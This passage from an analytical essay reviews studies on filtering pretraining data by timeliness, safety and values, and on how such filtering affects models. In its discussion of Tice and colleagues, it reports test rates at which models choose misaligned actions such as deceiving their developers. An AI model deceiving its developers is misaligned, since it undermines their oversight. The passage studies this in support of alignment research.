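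These experiments are feasible at a small scale. Minder and colleagues used about 790 GPU-hours to train a 1.7-billion-parameter model on 100 billion tokens, so three training sets with three seeds each would take about 7,100 GPU-hours, slightly more than the 6,300 they used for one 3-billion-parameter model. But a small experiment could miss a real effect. In their project, adding value reflections throughout pretraining reduced risky choices in moral dilemmas by only 2 points in the smaller model and by 18 points in the larger one, which was also trained on five times as much text.

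### A new score tested within quality tiers

In *Unlocking Latent Value*, Varshney, Lokegaonkar and colleagues (2026) ran a similar test at Amazon on timeliness, which is how long a document's information stays useful. The scale runs from breaking news to "completely evergreen" material such as mathematics and how-to guides. The team used a language model to rate 14 million web documents and trained smaller models to imitate its ratings. They then tested the timeliness score within tiers of a corpus that an ensemble of three classifiers had already sorted by quality.

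They first checked whether timeliness was redundant with any existing label, using NMI with the geometric mean of the two entropies as the divisor instead of the arithmetic mean used earlier. The highest NMI was 0.21, for document type, and the NMI for educational level was only 0.046. They conclude that timeliness captures something the existing labels do not.

As in the earlier examples, audience and time-sensitivity are strongly related despite their low NMI. Text for a general audience made up 93.4% of the most time-sensitive material but only 34.4% of the evergreen material.

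The training results are more convincing. Within each quality tier, models trained only on evergreen text generally predicted the correct answers to reasoning, math and coding problems better than models trained on unfiltered text. Models trained on evergreen text from the second-highest tier also did better on reasoning and coding than models trained on unfiltered text from the highest tier, so the evergreen filter picks up something useful that the general quality score does not.

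The team also added timeliness to a filter that already required a minimum educational level and depth of reasoning. This lowered the error measure by 31.4 points on one math test and 8.1 on another. Varshney and colleagues take this as proof that timeliness is not a proxy for the other two attributes. But the added requirement also cut the share of text kept from 33.5% to 10.3%, and stricter filters generally did better on math. A fairer control would have tightened the education and reasoning requirements until they also kept 10.3%.

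Document type may also explain part of the gain. News and editorials made up 88.9% of the most time-sensitive text and 0.6% of the evergreen text. The training comparisons did not hold document type constant. A value filter could have a similar effect if it mostly removed forums or tabloids.

A value study could copy the tiered design by sorting a corpus by educational quality, filtering for values within each tier, and comparing the result with an equally large random sample from the same tier and genre. It would need to add a test of values, because Varshney and colleagues measured only knowledge, reasoning and coding. It could also compare removing low-scoring documents with using them less. For timeliness, a mixture of 75% evergreen text reduced the error on one math test by 7.8%, while purely evergreen text reduced it by 11.8%.

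### What the existing training runs compared

No known training run has isolated the effect of a broad value score. The closest are the projects by Tice and colleagues and by Minder and colleagues, and Anthropic's attempt to remove dangerous knowledge (Chen, Tucker and colleagues, 2025, *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*).

| Experiment | What the filter selected on | What replaced the removed text | Control matched on quality and topic? |
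|---|---|---|---|
| Tice and colleagues | Discussion of AI, and negative mentions of intelligent non-human entities | Repeats of other documents in the corpus | No |
| Minder and colleagues | A safety score of 3 or more | Nothing | No |
| Chen and colleagues | Information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | More documents from a larger pool | No |

In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice and colleagues trained 6.9-billion-parameter models and asked them to choose between two actions in scenarios involving an AI. One of the two actions was misaligned, such as deceiving the AI's developers. A model guessing at random would choose the misaligned action 50% of the time.

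| Training data | Questions based on articles | Questions based on textbooks |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 45% | 40% |
| Filtered | 31% | 22% |
| Unfiltered, plus documents about misaligned AI | 51% | 40% |
| Unfiltered, plus documents about well-behaved AI | 9% | 6% |

Filtering reduced misaligned choices by 14 points on the article questions and 18 on the textbook questions. But the filter removed most discussion of AI, favorable or not. The team notes that the filtered model had seen little or nothing about how AI systems behave when the stakes are high, so it may have lacked expectations about them. The filtered training run also repeated more text, with 453.5 billion unique tokens out of 500 billion. A better test would compare removing only the unfavorable AI documents with removing equally well-written AI documents at random.

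The added documents allow a cleaner comparison because their topics and quality were probably similar. Language models wrote nearly equal numbers of documents about well-behaved and misaligned AI in similar scenarios, and each kind made up about 1% of the training data. On the article questions, models trained with the documents about well-behaved AI chose the misaligned action 9% of the time, compared with 51% for models trained with the documents about misaligned AI. Most of this difference should therefore come from how the AI behaves in the documents. The effect was also large on the textbook questions, which were not used to write the documents.

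That is strong evidence that the values in training documents can change a model, but it doesn't show that a filter can find useful value differences among ordinary web pages. The result also favors adding good documents over removing bad ones, since doing both worked about as well as only adding the good ones.

After all the models had gone through the same instruction and preference training, the one trained on extra documents about misaligned AI made fewer misaligned choices than the unfiltered one. A value filter could therefore look useful in a test right after pretraining but have no benefit, or even do harm, in the finished model. Each run took about 20,000 GPU-hours, so the team couldn't repeat the runs with different seeds to measure how much the results vary by chance.

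Synthetic Persona Pretraining (Minder et al.) included a filtered model mainly as a baseline for its value reflections. The filtered model was given the same batches of text as the ordinary model, but did not learn from documents with a safety score of 3 or more, which held 5.5% of the tokens. The rest of the training data was identical, but the filtered model learned from less text. The project had already drawn a benign sample with the same number of tokens as the excluded documents. Training another model that ignored this sample instead would have controlled for the amount of text, though not for quality or topic.

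At the smaller scale, the filtered model chose the action that fit the project's constitution on 30% of 678 test questions, compared with 26% for the ordinary model and 37% for the best model trained with reflections. Random guessing would score 25%. Each result has a margin of error of more than 3 points, so the filter's apparent gain could easily be due to chance. Even a real gain would be hard to attribute to values, because the safety classifier wrongly flagged so many documents that the filter may mainly have removed junk.

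At the larger scale, the filter did not noticeably change the models' priorities. Both the filtered and ordinary models ranked learning and creativity highest among 16 values, although the constitution mentions neither. The models trained on reflections from the start ranked truthfulness and justice highest.

Two smaller-scale variations come closer to a matched control. In one, the team replaced the reflections with short summaries of the same documents, and the model did about as well as the ordinary one on the constitution test, which suggests that the benefit came from the reflections' content. In the other, the model learned from the reflections but not from the harmful documents they were attached to, and most of the benefit on that test disappeared. Some documents that a value filter would remove may therefore be useful when the model also sees a judgment about them.

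Chen and colleagues tested Anthropic's harmful-knowledge filter by training pairs of models, one on filtered data and one on unfiltered data. Both models in a pair saw the same number of documents, because the filtered set was drawn from a larger pool to replace what the filter removed. Filtering lowered accuracy on questions about dangerous weapons knowledge from 33.7% to 30.8%. Guessing would get 25%, so the filter removed about a third of the model's advantage over chance.

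The team didn't match the data on topic, but they tested the models on harmless chemistry and biology, where an overly broad filter would have done the most damage. Performance there did not fall significantly, which is good evidence that the filter removed something more specific than science in general. However, the filter targeted knowledge, and the test did not measure whether the model had better values.

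The same experiment shows that a score can look informative without improving a filter. A large language model prompted with a constitution had the highest F1 of the classifiers tested, 0.96, compared with 0.94 for a smaller fine-tuned one. But when the team added the prompted classifier to the fine-tuned one as a second step, the combined filter slightly increased dangerous knowledge instead of reducing it. The F1 was measured on documents that a language model had written for the test, and Chen and colleagues suggest that real pretraining documents were too different. Developers should therefore be cautious about scoring web pages by prompting a model with a constitution.

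Adding a list of dangerous names and terms to the fine-tuned classifier didn't consistently help either. The team thinks the classifier was probably already catching most of the documents containing those terms, but they could only be sure whether the list helped by training the models. A value filter would be redundant in the same way if existing filters already caught most of the documents it flagged.

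### Could a redundant score still be useful?

A value score that selects much the same documents as existing filters could still be useful as a label that people can audit. Varshney and colleagues criticize general quality scores for combining many attributes into one opaque number, which prevents developers from selecting specific kinds of documents. A score based on a written constitution could show why a developer removed a page, for example because it argues that some races should rule others, which is a much better explanation than a quality score of 0.31. Outsiders could then dispute the constitution or its application.

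This argument works only if the label is accurate. A value score can be redundant because pages with bad values also happen to be badly written in a particular corpus. Its labels would still be correct, and it might make different selections on another corpus. A score can also be redundant because the scorer mistakes bad writing for bad values, which would make its labels false and an audit based on them misleading. Both cases could produce the same correlation and overlap, but editing documents, as described earlier, would distinguish them.

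Labeling documents can take far less compute than generating written explanations. Minder and colleagues' safety classifier took about 579 GPU-hours to score a pool of roughly 1.15 trillion tokens. Generating short reflections on 51.4 million documents took about 13,000 GPU-hours, twice as many as training the 3-billion-parameter model. That ratio would be lower for a larger model trained on the same text, and an auditor may need explanations only for a sample of the removed pages.

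### Does filtering still help with more computing power?

Any benefit from filtering may also depend on model size and length of training. Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026), in *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, compared a random 670-million-token sample of Common Crawl with five filtered versions of it. Small models did better with filtered text, but models with at least 330 million parameters did best on the unfiltered sample if they trained on it for long enough. Even adding documents with their words in random order improved the larger models after enough training.

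The computation needed for unfiltered text to beat filtered text grows quickly with the size of the corpus. A 1-billion-parameter model needed about one pass through the 670-million-token sample for unfiltered text to beat a standard filter, but about ten passes through a 10-billion-token sample. For a 240-trillion-token version of Common Crawl, Mohri and colleagues project that the crossover would come at around 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, about 2,000 times as many as in the largest training run they cite. This projection extends far beyond their experiments. Developers with less computing power than that would still have reason to filter.

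These results weaken the case for a value filter that improves a model only by removing junk. They are less relevant to a filter that changes the model's values, because the experiments measured how well models predicted text and answered standard questions, and the models had no training after pretraining. A developer might accept slightly worse predictions to get better conduct, just as toxicity filters can reduce toxic output while weakening other abilities.

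Mohri and colleagues think that large models can separate junk from useful text but cannot identify false statements that look reliable, an exception that could matter for values. A model trained often on the claim that Copenhagen is the capital of France will learn the wrong capital. They found little text of this kind when they searched Common Crawl for documents related to four subjects of a standard exam. Documents that supported the correct answers outnumbered those that contradicted them by more than ten to one, although most did neither.

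A large model might learn to imitate abusive forum posts only in similar settings, because their surroundings make them easy to recognize. But a courteous racist essay looks like any other essay, so the model might carry its views into ordinary answers. If so, value filtering would remain useful for the documents that existing filters are most likely to miss. One could test this by adding such essays to one copy of a corpus and abusive posts to another, then training models of increasing size on each. If this is right, the harm from the posts should shrink as the models grow, while the harm from the essays should persist.
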